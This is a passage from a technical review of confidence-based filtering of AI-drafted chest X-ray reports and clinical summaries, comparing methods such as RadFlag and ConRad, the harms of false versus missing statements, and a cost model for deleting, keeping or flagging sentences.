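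In the other study, Zhang and colleagues tested RadFlag on drafts from MedVersa and RaDialog. A sampled report adds to a sentence's score even if it supports the sentence only partly. For example, if the draft puts the tip of a breathing tube 2.5 inches above the point where the windpipe divides and a sample puts it at 3.5 inches, the sample still counts as support. The team counted a sentence as correct only if the reference report fully supported it. The exception was normal findings, which counted as correct unless the reference contradicted them, because radiologists often don't mention normal findings.

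Conformal risk control sets the threshold. This method is related to conformal filtering but has nearly the opposite aim. It limits how often the system flags a correct sentence, regardless of how many errors remain in the text. With 300 labelled reports and a limit of 5%, the thresholds were six supporting reports out of ten for MedVersa and four out of ten for RaDialog.

The results on 208 test reports were:

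| Generator | Limit | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Wrong sentences missed | Correct sentences kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 2% | 84 | 19 | 438 | 887 |
| MedVersa | 5% | 147 | 54 | 375 | 852 |
| RaDialog | 2% | 84 | 24 | 560 | 687 |
| RaDialog | 5% | 153 | 61 | 491 | 650 |

At the 5% limit, deleting the sentences flagged in MedVersa's reports would remove 28% of its wrong sentences and 6% of its correct ones. For RaDialog, it would remove 24% of the wrong sentences and 9% of the correct ones. Both systems lose more than 5% of their correct sentences because the limit applies to correct flagged sentences as a share of all sentences, which is 3.8% for MedVersa and 4.5% for RaDialog. A hospital that wanted to lose at most 5% of its correct sentences would need a stricter limit.

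Zhang and colleagues then deleted the flagged sentences and compared the remaining reports with the references. These are precision and recall for RadGraph's terms:

| Generator | Limit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | No deletion | 0.379 | 0.275 |
| MedVersa | 2% | 0.390 | 0.268 |
| MedVersa | 5% | 0.395 | 0.256 |
| RaDialog | No deletion | 0.308 | 0.241 |
| RaDialog | 2% | 0.328 | 0.232 |
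| RaDialog | 5% | 0.344 | 0.221 |

Deletion at the 5% limit raised MedVersa's precision by 4% and lowered its recall by 7%. It raised RaDialog's precision by 12% and lowered its recall by 8%. Some of MedVersa's reports lost every sentence, but excluding them changed its precision and recall by only 0.001. RadCliQ, a combined score on which lower is better, got slightly worse for MedVersa (from 1.085 to 1.106 without the empty reports) and stayed almost the same for RaDialog. Zhang and colleagues call the overall effect relatively minor.

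The system flagged more wrong sentences for every correct one at the stricter 2% limit (4.4 with MedVersa and 3.5 with RaDialog) than at 5% (2.7 and 2.5). If RaDialog's drafts start with a GREEN score of 0.294, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, deletion has to remove at least 3.4 wrong sentences per correct one to avoid lowering the score. The 2% limit would just achieve that, but it leaves 87% of RaDialog's errors in the text.

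RadFlag can also flag whole reports. Among MedVersa's drafts, the 57 with at least two flagged sentences averaged 4.2 wrong sentences, while the other 151 averaged 1.9. For RaDialog, the gap was smaller (3.6 against 2.7). RaDialog's flagged reports also had higher recall than the others (0.262 against 0.232), so withholding them would discard some of the more complete drafts. One likely reason is that the rule counts flagged sentences without adjusting for length, and a longer report has more room for both errors and correct findings.

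### Why the results don't give one answer

Comparing each loss with the loss from random deletion makes the experiments easier to place side by side. Several of these figures are derived from the published counts:

| Experiment | Sentences deleted | Correct content lost | Loss from random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, most uncertain 13% | 13% | 5% | 12% |
| RadFlag on MedVersa, 5% limit | 14% | 6% | 14% |
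| RadFlag on RaDialog, 5% limit | 16% | 9% | 16% |
| Untrained MedGemma, threshold of 8 | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| ConRad, threshold of 6 | 27% | 18% | 27% |
| ConRad, threshold of 8 | 67% | 56% | 67% |

Deleting sentences based on agreement between samples seems to keep more correct content than using an untrained model's own ratings, when about the same share of text is deleted. ConRad's training may have closed some of that gap, but its thresholds delete too much for a fair comparison. Because the first deletions are the easiest to get right, any score looks worse when it is used to delete two thirds of the text.

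The definition of "correct" also varies. RadFlag counts normal findings as correct even if the reference doesn't mention them, which makes drafts look more accurate. By that rule, 63% of MedVersa's sentences were correct. Wang and colleagues measured recall in single terms, so deleting a sentence with one wrong word still lowers recall because its other words are lost too. Zhang and colleagues also chose test reports with few references to earlier exams, because such references are hard to judge.

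The metrics also differ in how well they track clinical quality. In the study by Kontogeorgis and colleagues, RadGraph F1 had a rank correlation of 0.372 with radiologists' judgments, about half of GREEN's. A small change in RadGraph precision or recall after deletion is therefore weak evidence that a report became better or worse for a patient.

So the table doesn't show that RadFlag's method is better than ConRad's. To compare the two methods, an experiment would have to use the same drafts and correctness labels for both, and delete the same number of sentences.

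### More accurate drafts and other kinds of clinical text

Newer systems start with far fewer errors, which changes what deletion removes. CARE, the flagging system from Bedi and colleagues, offers the best evidence on this. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the summaries and GPT-5-mini scored each sentence against the source text. The published error and flagging rates make it possible to estimate what deleting the flagged sentences would have cost:

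| Text summarized | Unsupported sentences | Unsupported sentences flagged | Supported sentences flagged | Supported sentences flagged per unsupported one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor-patient conversations | 4.4% | 87.5% | 10% | 2.6 |
| Notes from a hospital stay | 6.1% | 85.7% | 9% | 1.6 |
| X-ray findings | 6.6% | 82.9% | 20% | 3.5 |
| Notes for a discharge summary | 8.5% | 94.9% | 16% | 1.8 |
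| Biomedical articles | 4.4% | 86.2% | 4% | 1.0 |

Deletion would have removed at least 83% of the unsupported sentences in the summaries and at most 20% of the supported ones. With ConRad's ratings, removing 75% of the wrong sentences from X-ray drafts meant also removing 56% of the correct ones. Checking summaries is easier because GPT-5-mini can compare a summary with its source text, whereas the evidence for an X-ray draft is in the image.

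Even with such good scores, a filter would have deleted at least as many supported sentences as unsupported ones in every row, because so few sentences were unsupported. For the X-ray summaries, deleting a quarter of the text would have raised the share of supported sentences from 93.4% to about 98.5%. Some of that deletion was avoidable, because the threshold was stricter than the target required.

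Deletion works worst when an accurate model is paired with a poor confidence score. Li and colleagues also tested ConfLVLM on descriptions of ordinary photographs. With GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate of the four models they tried, the filter caught 85% of the false claims. But its F1 for finding them was only 0.100, which implies that about 19 of every 20 deleted claims were true. The proportion was about the same for random deletion. The filter met its 90% target mainly by deleting a lot of text.

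The amount of correct content lost can also differ between normal and abnormal findings. In the labelling task Shetty and colleagues studied, raising the threshold for findings marked as present from 0.36 to 0.91 increased precision from 92.7% to 97.8%. It also cut coverage, the share of cases the model handled without an expert, from 98.8% to 64.6%. For findings marked as absent, coverage was still 89.0% at a threshold of 0.95. If a drafting model behaved the same way, a single strict threshold would delete a larger share of abnormal findings than of normal ones, and the report would make the patient seem healthier than they are.

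The strongest results for X-ray drafts come from MAIRA-X, described in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*. Radiologists found a sentence error in 12.3% of its reports, compared with 11.0% of radiologist-written reports. Since 87.7% of the drafts had no sentence errors before filtering, a conformal filter with a 90% target would need to remove the errors from only a few drafts in every hundred, so it could use a low threshold and might delete very little. A 95% target would be much harder to meet, since the filter would have to remove every error from about six in ten of the faulty drafts. How much correct text it would delete in the process depends on how confident the model is in its remaining mistakes, and the MAIRA-X study didn't test deletion.

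## Why correct sentences receive low confidence

Deletion removes correct sentences because their confidence scores overlap with those of wrong sentences. Some of the overlap comes from the model's inability to distinguish correct sentences from wrong ones, and the rest comes from how researchers score and label the sentences.

### The scores of correct and wrong sentences overlap

ConRad's AUROC of 0.633 means that in a random pair of one correct and one wrong sentence, the correct one has the higher rating only about 63% of the time, counting ties as half.

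The counts that Bani-Harouni and colleagues give for each threshold make it possible to work out how the ratings are spread:

| ConRad's rating | Share of all correct sentences | Share of all wrong sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 18% | 33% |
| 6 or 7 | 38% | 42% |
| 8 or 9 | 43% | 25% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.5% |

When one correct and one wrong sentence are picked at random, the correct one falls in a higher row of ratings 46% of the time, in the same row 32% of the time, and in a lower row 22% of the time. No threshold can therefore separate the two groups. Deleting only the lowest-rated row removes 18% of the correct sentences. A threshold low enough to keep every correct sentence would probably delete very little.

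A better score reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. In the bell-curve model from the previous section, the two curves share 81% of their area at an AUROC of 0.633, 49% at 0.834 (the AUROC of the smaller sentence checker from Thomas and colleagues), and about a quarter at 0.95.

Stated confidence can also fail because the model uses too few different numbers. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026), MedGemma classified small images of bowel tissue and stated the same confidence 96% of the time, so those numbers can't usefully rank its answers. Yet within two of the image classes, MedGemma's internal probability for its chosen label ranked its answers well, with AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.880.

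### Better calibration doesn't separate them

Suppose a hospital recalibrates ConRad by replacing each rating with the share of correct sentences in its row of the table. Ratings of 0 to 5 become 0.28, ratings of 6 or 7 become 0.40, ratings of 8 or 9 become 0.56, and a 10 becomes 0.64. The new scores are perfectly calibrated on these sentences, but no sentence has moved ahead of another in the ranking. Deleting sentences that score below 0.5 would now remove every sentence ConRad originally rated below 8, including 56% of all correct sentences.

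If confidence scores are calibrated, some correct sentences will have low scores. Of 1,000 sentences with a calibrated score of 0.4, about 400 are correct, and deleting every sentence that scores below 0.5 removes all of them. Fewer correct sentences would be lost if the scores were closer to 0 or 1 and still calibrated, but that requires better information about each sentence.

Calibration can improve while ranking gets slightly worse. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, tested eight uncertainty measures on 12 vision-language models answering multiple-choice questions about medical images. The best ECE fell from 0.439 for the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma to 0.187 for the 27-billion-parameter version, but the best AUROC also fell, from 0.578 to 0.562.

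At the extreme, *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.4975 for stated confidence, again on bowel tissue. That is no better than chance, so the scores would be useless for choosing what to delete even if they were perfectly calibrated.

### Uncommon findings and unusual wording

RadFlag scores each sentence by how many of ten sampled reports support it, so a finding that the model mentions only now and then gets a low score even when it is real. Zhang and colleagues sorted the flagged sentences by subject. The last two column headings in their breakdown appear to be swapped. As printed, the correct sentences that MedVersa's filter accepted add up to 375 and the wrong ones to 852, the reverse of the overall results. With the headings corrected, these are the correct sentences that RadFlag flagged at the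 5% limit:

| Subject | MedVersa | RaDialog |
|---|---|---|
| Devices, such as tubes and pacemakers | 9 of 42 (21%) | 5 of 44 (11%) |
| Lungs | 15 of 202 (7%) | 19 of 177 (11%) |
| Heart and central chest | 14 of 230 (6%) | 16 of 150 (11%) |
| Pleura (the lining around the lungs) | 7 of 334 (2%) | 9 of 260 (3%) |
| Bones | 0 of 50 (0%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| Other | 9 of 48 (19%) | 7 of 43 (16%) |
| All | 54 of 906 (6%) | 61 of 711 (9%) |

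In MedVersa's drafts, correct sentences about devices were flagged at about ten times the rate of correct sentences about the pleura. The gap is smaller for RaDialog, and the device figures come from few sentences.

Low confidence in MedVersa's device sentences was reasonable, since 77% of them were wrong. RadFlag flagged 54 of those wrong sentences along with the 9 correct ones, a much better ratio than for the pleura, where it flagged 9 wrong and 7 correct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a separate threshold for each subject could help. A more lenient threshold for devices would keep some correct sentences, but it would also let through more errors on the subject where MedVersa makes the most.

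RadFlag flagged none of MedVersa's 50 correct sentences about bones, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. These sentences probably escaped flagging because most of them described normal bones. Under RadFlag's instructions, GPT-4 counts a normal statement as supported by any sampled report that doesn't contradict it, even one that never mentions bones. An abnormal finding or a device is supported only by reports that mention it or something close to it. If half of the ten samples leave out a feeding tube, a correct sentence about the tube scores 5 and falls below MedVersa's threshold of 6. "No rib fracture" scores 10 as long as no sample reports a fracture.

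This suggests that deletion increases the share of routine normal statements in a report, though the published counts don't separate normal sentences from abnormal ones. The effect looks small at this threshold. Among MedVersa's correct sentences, deletion would raise the share about the pleura from 36.9% to 38.4% and lower the share about devices from 4.6% to 3.9%. A stricter threshold could have a larger effect.

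Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, was rare in the training data and is a more worrying case. Across all of RaDialog's reports, the uncertainty scores from Wang and colleagues accounted for about 28% of the variation in GREEN. For reports involving pneumothorax, they accounted for less than 1% (a correlation of −0.08), so they were almost no help in judging those reports. Because these figures are for whole reports, they don't show whether correct sentences about a pneumothorax scored low.

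Thomas and colleagues' results may contradict this less than they seem to. Their smaller checker did better on sentences containing the word "pneumothorax" (F1 of 0.865) than on those containing "consolidation", which means lung tissue filled with fluid or other material (F1 of 0.664). But reports routinely include "no pneumothorax", so many of the 215 pneumothorax sentences were probably denials that were easy to check. A good average for a word can hide poor performance on the few patients who have the condition.

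The same pattern appears across types of medical image. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model that Fazla and colleagues tested, uncertainty scores ranked answers best for MRI scans, where accuracy was 69%. They ranked answers worst for endoscopy and tissue slides, where accuracy was 32% to 34% and no method had an AUROC above about 0.60. For some of the other models, the link between accuracy and ranking was weaker or reversed.

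Unusual wording can also lower a score based on token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues ranked MedVersa's reports by average token probability. The ten lowest-ranked reports averaged 2.1 wrong sentences, fewer than the 2.7 in the rest. Flagging the lowest 54 worked better, as those reports averaged 3.2 wrong sentences compared with 2.5 in the rest. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results to the many valid ways of describing the same finding.

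### Sentences that make several claims

One doubtful detail can lower the score of a whole sentence. For example, a report may say, "The feeding tube ends in the stomach, and there is a small left effusion." If nine of ten sampled reports mention the tube and three mention the effusion, averaging the scores of the two claims gives the sentence 0.6. Counting only the samples that support the whole sentence gives it 0.3 at most. Both scores are below a threshold of 0.7, so the filter deletes the sentence either way, including the well-supported claim about the tube.

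Longer sentences tend to receive lower confidence, even when every detail is fairly reliable, because they often contain more claims. If each claim has a 90% chance of being correct and the claims are independent, a sentence with three claims has a 73% chance of being entirely correct, and one with five claims has a 59% chance.

*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a sentence saying that Marie Curie, a Polish physicist, won the Nobel Prize in 1901 (she won it in 1903). A single uncertainty score of 0.52 for the whole sentence does not show which part is uncertain. When each phrase is scored separately, "Polish physicist" has an uncertainty of 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" 0.12 and "1901" 0.81. The paper's method, which reads a language model's internal activations, identified uncertain phrases with an AUROC of 0.908 to 0.944. However, the test measured agreement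 with repeated samples instead of with the facts, so an error that the model repeats every time would count as certain.

Splitting text into single claims lets a filter delete the claim about the effusion and keep the one about the tube. It also seems to improve the scores. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods that score text by its agreement with repeated samples. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, though the tests used general knowledge, not clinical text.

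Splitting can also introduce errors, because another language model usually does it. Huang and colleagues instruct theirs to preserve negation, uncertainty, side, severity, measurements and comparisons. If the model splits "no effusion or pneumothorax" into "no effusion" and "pneumothorax", the second claim means that a pneumothorax is present, which the original sentence correctly denied. "Pneumonia or partial collapse" is also hard to split. The radiologist may be sure that one of the two is present without knowing which, so each claim alone deserves a low score even though the original sentence is right.

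Deleting one claim from a sentence also leaves the rest incomplete. In "a hazy area at the left base, which may be pneumonia", removing the hazy area leaves "which may be pneumonia" with nothing to refer to. The remaining text then has to be rewritten, which can change how certain a finding sounds.

### Correct sentences that count as wrong

Some of the apparent overlap comes from the labels. GPT-4, which labelled the sentences for RadFlag, agreed with clinicians on 84% of the sentences they checked, and its mistakes went in both directions:

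| | Clinicians: supported | Clinicians: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: supported | 279 | 47 |
| GPT-4: not supported | 42 | 179 |

GPT-4 labeled 221 sentences unsupported, but the clinicians considered 42 of them (19%) supported. If GPT-4 made this error at the same rate on the sentences that RadFlag flagged in MedVersa's reports, deletion would remove about 74 supported sentences instead of 54. The true number may be lower, because low-scoring sentences that GPT-4 also labels unsupported are probably wrong more often than average.

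The 84% doesn't account for mistakes in the reference reports, because the clinicians compared sentences with the reports and not with the X-rays. RadFlag assumes radiologists list every abnormality, but a radiologist might leave out an old rib fracture because it doesn't affect the patient's care. A draft that correctly mentions the fracture then loses credit. RadFlag is more lenient about normal findings that the reference leaves out, which again favors routine statements.

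Huang and colleagues' judge separates statements that the reference contradicts from those it doesn't address. They say clearly that the second label means only that the text provides no evidence. But for statements in the draft, their main score adds the two together.

Label errors make every score look worse at ranking than it is. If the errors are unrelated to the scores, then:

Measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

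Here a is the share of sentences labelled correct that are really wrong, and b is the share labelled wrong that are really correct. In the clinicians' check of GPT-4, a was 14% and b was 19%. At those error rates, a confidence score that ranked sentences perfectly would have a measured AUROC of only 0.83, and a measured value of 0.633 would correspond to a true value of about 0.70. ConRad's labels came from a different judge, so these figures are only a rough guide, but label errors seem to explain some of ConRad's weak ranking and probably not most of it.

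The labeling errors may not be random, however. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 both to score sentences and to label them, and they warn that mistakes common to both steps could inflate their results. When bad labels serve as training data, as with ConRad, they also distort the scores.

### Confident errors

The reverse failure is a wrong sentence with a high score. The scores from Wang and colleagues were better at picking out a report's worst sentence than its best one, and a second generator showed the same pattern as RaDialog:

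| Generator | Most uncertain sentence was the least precise | Least uncertain sentence was the most precise |
|---|---|---|
| RaDialog | 82.9% | 59.1% |
| CheXpert Plus model | 81.2% | 59.6% |

In about four reports in ten, the sentence with the best score was not the most precise one. It may still have been correct, since another sentence may have been only slightly more precise. But Wang and colleagues conclude that their method handles confident hallucinations poorly, and they suggest adding a separate fact-checking module. Their rule for sentences without recognizable clinical terms inflates the first column, which explains part of the gap between the columns.

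High-confidence errors also lead to the deletion of correct sentences, because removing the errors requires a higher threshold. About a quarter of ConRad's wrong sentences are rated 8 or higher, and raising the threshold to 10 to remove them also deletes nearly all the correct sentences. Conformal filtering has the same weakness, since a few high-confidence errors in the calibration drafts can raise the threshold for every other report.

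### Whether stronger models rank their own statements better

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The best results come from *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), which tested models that assign a probability to each possible answer. On 1,273 questions, the AUROC was 0.901 for Jev, which Huang and colleagues used as a judge, and 0.895 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions. When the models gave an answer a probability of at least 0.90, Jev was wrong 1.7% of the time and Luna 2.7%.

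A hospital choosing a model for a filter would want to know its high-confidence error rate as well as its AUROC. Two other models in that comparison, Mercury Decide and Clef, both had an AUROC of 0.865, but 7.4% of Mercury Decide's high-confidence answers were wrong, compared with 3.4% of Clef's.

Newer models can also make far fewer confident errors. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked five models 500 medical exam questions and counted wrong answers with a stated confidence of about 0.8 or more. These made up 18.0% of all answers from GPT-4o and 3.4% from GPT-5, although GPT-5 was only about four percentage points more accurate. Some of the improvement is better calibration, because GPT-5 stated lower confidence on average (0.81 compared with 0.91). The figures don't show how well either model's confidence ranked its correct answers above its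 wrong ones.

GPT-5 did worse in another part of the study, in which the researchers replaced the right answer with an option for insufficient information. It chose one of the wrong answers 80.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-5's average confidence fell to 0.69, so a threshold would catch many of those answers, but 18.6% of its responses were still wrong and highly confident.

Larger or more accurate models aren't reliably better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) gave several OpenAI models invented cases of memory loss caused by either Alzheimer's disease or depression. The AUROC of their stated confidence was 0.919 for GPT-5, 0.873 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.786 for GPT-4.1 mini, even though mini was slightly more accurate than nano. These three models each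 had 108 scored answers and were about 95% accurate, so each figure depends on only four to six errors. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC is undefined.

In the tests by Fazla and colleagues, the best AUROC rose from 0.657 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL to 0.720 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, while MedGemma's fell slightly with size. *Reverse Probing* (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal signals to find uncertain words in clinical summaries, and the classifiers did worse with 70-billion-parameter models than with smaller ones. It also suggests that medical training may make a model more confident about medical content in general, which would hide the signals a classifier relies on and could be one reason such training might not help.

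Most of these studies used multiple-choice questions, and none measured how well a current frontier model ranks the sentences in its own chest X-ray reports. The closest evidence comes from a checker that Thomas and colleagues enlarged from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Its AUROC rose from 0.834 to 0.841 on drafts from the familiar generator and from 0.729 to 0.754 on drafts from a new one, but both gains are within the margin of error.

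## Whether a false statement or a missing one does more harm

Deleting doubtful sentences leaves fewer false statements in a report but more missing findings. GREEN counts the two errors equally, but they may not harm patients equally. A patient could undergo a needless procedure if the report describes a collapsed lung that isn't there, or go untreated if it omits a real one.

The limited evidence on whether false or missing statements do more harm comes mostly from AI-written visit notes and hospital summaries, not X-ray reports. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization, only one of which analyzed the risks to patients.

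### How often each error occurs

The largest study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), compared 450 notes with transcripts of primary care consultations. The notes came from 18 experiments, most of which varied the instructions or workflow for GPT-4. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The notes had 12,999 sentences, of which 191 (1.47%) contained something the conversation didn't support. The transcripts had 49,590 sentences, of which 1,712 (3.45%) were relevant but missing from the notes. That is about 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions per note.

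Other studies counted how many documents contained each type of error. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues asked doctors to rate AI-drafted notes on their own patients. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had emergency doctors check summaries written by GPT-4. Stanford (2026) reported on a hospital trial of MedAgentBrief, a system that writes summaries.

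| Study | Documents checked | Invented content | Other false content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 | 11.5% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Williams and colleagues | 100 | 42% | 10% | 47% |
| Stanford | 100 | 2% | 20% | 25% |

Omissions are the most common type of error in every row, but splitting false content into two types makes it look rarer than it is. Taylor and colleagues, for example, counted 64 notes with omissions, 41 with inventions and 33 with real information that the software had misattributed or got wrong. The two types of false statement together were about as common as omissions.

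Omissions were the most common error in a test of two commercial AI scribes, which write notes from recorded visits. For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had people read out scripts based on 11 real visits. The 44 draft notes contained 127 errors. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

Ordinary review may also miss many omissions. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested software that searches a patient's record for facts missing from an AI-written hospital summary. Two clinicians reviewed its ten best candidates for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 meaningful omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.84. The true number could be higher, because they reviewed only ten candidates per summary. Their disagreement shows that it's often unclear what a summary has to include.

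A 2026 comparison in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* also found AI notes less thorough than clinicians' notes. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardized primary care visits. Thirty raters, who didn't know who wrote each note, preferred the human notes in every case. The AI notes did especially poorly on thoroughness, organization and usefulness, and scored up to 23 points lower on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

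Some of the recordings were difficult. NEJM Clinician mentions speakers with accents in two of the five, background noise in one, and masks on both speakers in one. The AI notes also scored lower on accuracy. The raters scored overall quality and didn't count errors, so the results don't show whether missing or false content did more harm.

In chest X-ray reports written by Med-PaLM-M, an older Google model, mistakes in the text were, by contrast, about twice as common as missing findings. Radiologists found 0.25 to 0.29 clinical errors and 0.12 to 0.13 omissions per report, according to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*.

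The broadest review of AI-written imaging reports is from September 2026. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, identified 101 studies but couldn't pool their results, because no two had measured the same outcome in a comparable way. They rated the certainty of the safety evidence as very low. One of the larger studies in the review had readers judge AI and radiologist reports on the same chest X-rays:

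| Readers' judgment | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a false finding | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| Misses a finding | 18.5% | 17.8% |

Missed findings were more common than false ones in both the AI and the radiologists' reports. But the AI reports were 1.6 percentage points worse than the radiologists' on false findings and only 0.7 points worse on missed ones. This slightly favors deletion, which targets false findings, where the gap was larger. The evidence is weak because several readers rated the same reports and the figures don't show how serious the errors were.

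### How serious clinicians judge each error

Asgari and colleagues called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By that definition, 44% of the invented sentences were major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Major invented sentences were most common in the Plan section, which contains instructions for colleagues and patients. Of all the invented sentences, 30% negated something relevant that had been established in the conversation.

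These results favor deletion because they suggest that a typical false statement is more dangerous than a typical missing one. But omissions were so common that the notes still contained 286 major omissions, compared with 84 major inventions. Deleting sentences can remove some inventions, but it can't reduce the number of omissions and may increase it.

All the study's authors worked for Tortus, which makes note-writing software, and they tested only one model, which is now old. The balance between inventions and omissions also changed with the instructions given to the model. One set-up produced 1 major invention and 10 major omissions in 25 notes, while another produced 2 major inventions and no major omissions. A hospital may therefore be able to reduce omissions by changing the instructions before it considers any filter.

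The ratings from Taylor and colleagues also support deletion, but less strongly. Doctors scored each error from 0 to 5 by how much it could harm the patient if uncorrected. Of the 41 inventions, 9 (22%) scored 4 or 5, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions (11%). One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the doctor's plan. Another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. The doctors were volunteers rating their own visits, so another group might have scored the same errors differently.

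Williams and colleagues found the opposite for inventions, which averaged 0.42 on a harm scale from 0 to 7, compared with 0.67 for omissions. Statements that contradicted the original note averaged 0.70. Many inventions were fairly harmless, such as generic advice about when to return to the hospital. Another 15 inventions filled gaps where someone had removed private details from the records for research, which wouldn't happen in ordinary use.

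One of those gap-filling inventions was the worst error in the study, with a harm score of 6. The summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was a migraine. The next two errors were omissions, each scoring 4. One summary didn't mention that staff had activated the emergency response for a stroke, and the other left out an eye pressure measurement. A single doctor assigned all the harm scores.

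Individual cases don't settle the question either. In the Stanford trial, the only summary that a doctor rated as likely to cause moderate harm didn't mention that the patient had already finished a course of antibiotics, so the new tablets could look like a continuation of treatment. Independent reviewers later decided that it posed no risk. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten doctors and suggests that omissions may be the larger threat overall. But its example of a dangerous error is a false statement, in which the software described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" instead of "moderate".

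Deleting a correct sentence may do more harm than these averages for omissions suggest. The drafting model had included the sentence, which suggests it was worth reporting, whereas many of the omissions in these studies were details that the model had left out. Omissions are also harder to notice. Biro and colleagues point out that a doctor can recognize a false statement on the page but has to remember the visit to realize that something is missing.

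### The cost of deleting, keeping or flagging a sentence

A simple model can combine these judgments with the quality of the confidence score and the reviewer. It uses six quantities:

- p is the chance that the sentence is correct
- F is the harm of leaving in a false statement
- M is the harm of losing a correct one
- R is the cost of having a clinician check the sentence
- d is the chance that the clinician catches a false sentence
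- w is the chance that the clinician wrongly strikes out a true one

The expected costs are then:

Delete: pM

Keep unmarked: (1 − p)F

Flag: R + (1 − p)(1 − d)F + pwM

Deleting a low-confidence sentence does harm only if the sentence was correct, and keeping it unmarked does harm only if it was false. Flagging it always takes the clinician's time, and also does harm if the clinician misses a false statement or strikes out a true one.

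Flagging is cheaper than deleting when:

R + (1 − p)(1 − d)F + pwM < pM

Expanding the second term and moving everything with p to the right gives:

R + (1 − d)F < p × [(1 − d)F + (1 − w)M]

So flagging is better when:

p > (R + (1 − d)F) / ((1 − d)F + (1 − w)M)

Suppose, for illustration, that F is 10, M is 6, R is 0.5, d is 0.8 and w is 0.1. One false statement then does as much harm as 20 checks, and the clinician catches four out of five false sentences. The cutoff is (0.5 + 2)/(2 + 5.4) = 0.34.

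The first three rows of the next table are for sentences that ConRad rated 0 to 5, 6 or 7, and 8 or 9, using the shares correct in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' results. The last row is for a sentence with a 95% chance of being correct:

| Chance of being correct | Delete | Keep unmarked | Flag, d = 0.8 | Flag, d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1.68 | 7.20 | 2.11 | 4.99 |
| 0.40 | 2.40 | 6.00 | 1.94 | 4.34 |
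| 0.56 | 3.36 | 4.40 | 1.72 | 3.48 |
| 0.95 | 5.70 | 0.50 | 1.17 | 1.37 |

With a good reviewer, deletion is best for the lowest-rated group and flagging is best for the next two. The sentence with a 95% chance of being correct should stay unmarked, because the burden of checking it outweighs the harm that checking would prevent. Flagging stops being worthwhile when p rises above (dF − R)/(dF + wM), which is 0.87 here.

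The best choice depends on the reviewer's accuracy as well as the confidence score. If the reviewer catches only 40% of false sentences, the lower cutoff rises to (0.5 + 6)/(6 + 5.4) = 0.57 and the upper one falls to 0.76. Deletion then has the lowest expected loss for all three ConRad groups in the table, which contain more than 99% of ConRad's sentences.

A worse reviewer can make flagging pointless at any score. Deleting and keeping cost the same when p is F/(F + M), and flagging has its best chance of winning at that point. It does so only if:

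R < (d − w) × FM/(F + M)

With these numbers, flagging is worthwhile only if d is above 0.23. Below that, the hospital should delete sentences with less than a 62.5% chance of being correct and leave the rest unmarked.

The ratio of F to M also matters, and the published studies disagree about it. As a rough test, the next table keeps F at 10 and sets M from each study's severity ratings. For Asgari and colleagues, the ratio comes from the share of errors that were major. For the other two studies, it comes from average severity, with all types of false content combined.

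| Source of the ratio | M when F is 10 | Cutoff for flagging |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 3.8 | 0.46 |
| Taylor and colleagues | 8.2 | 0.27 |
| Williams and colleagues | 14.3 | 0.17 |

A hospital should delete both of ConRad's lower-rated groups if it uses the first ratio, and flag both if it uses either of the other two. The ratios don't really measure harm, because a severity score of 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2. But they show that the choice between deleting and flagging can depend on which study a hospital trusts.

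The model also assumes that deleting a false sentence loses nothing, although a nearly correct one still contains useful information. It also assumes that the scores are calibrated, which a hospital would have to check on its own labelled drafts.

### A draft read beside the image

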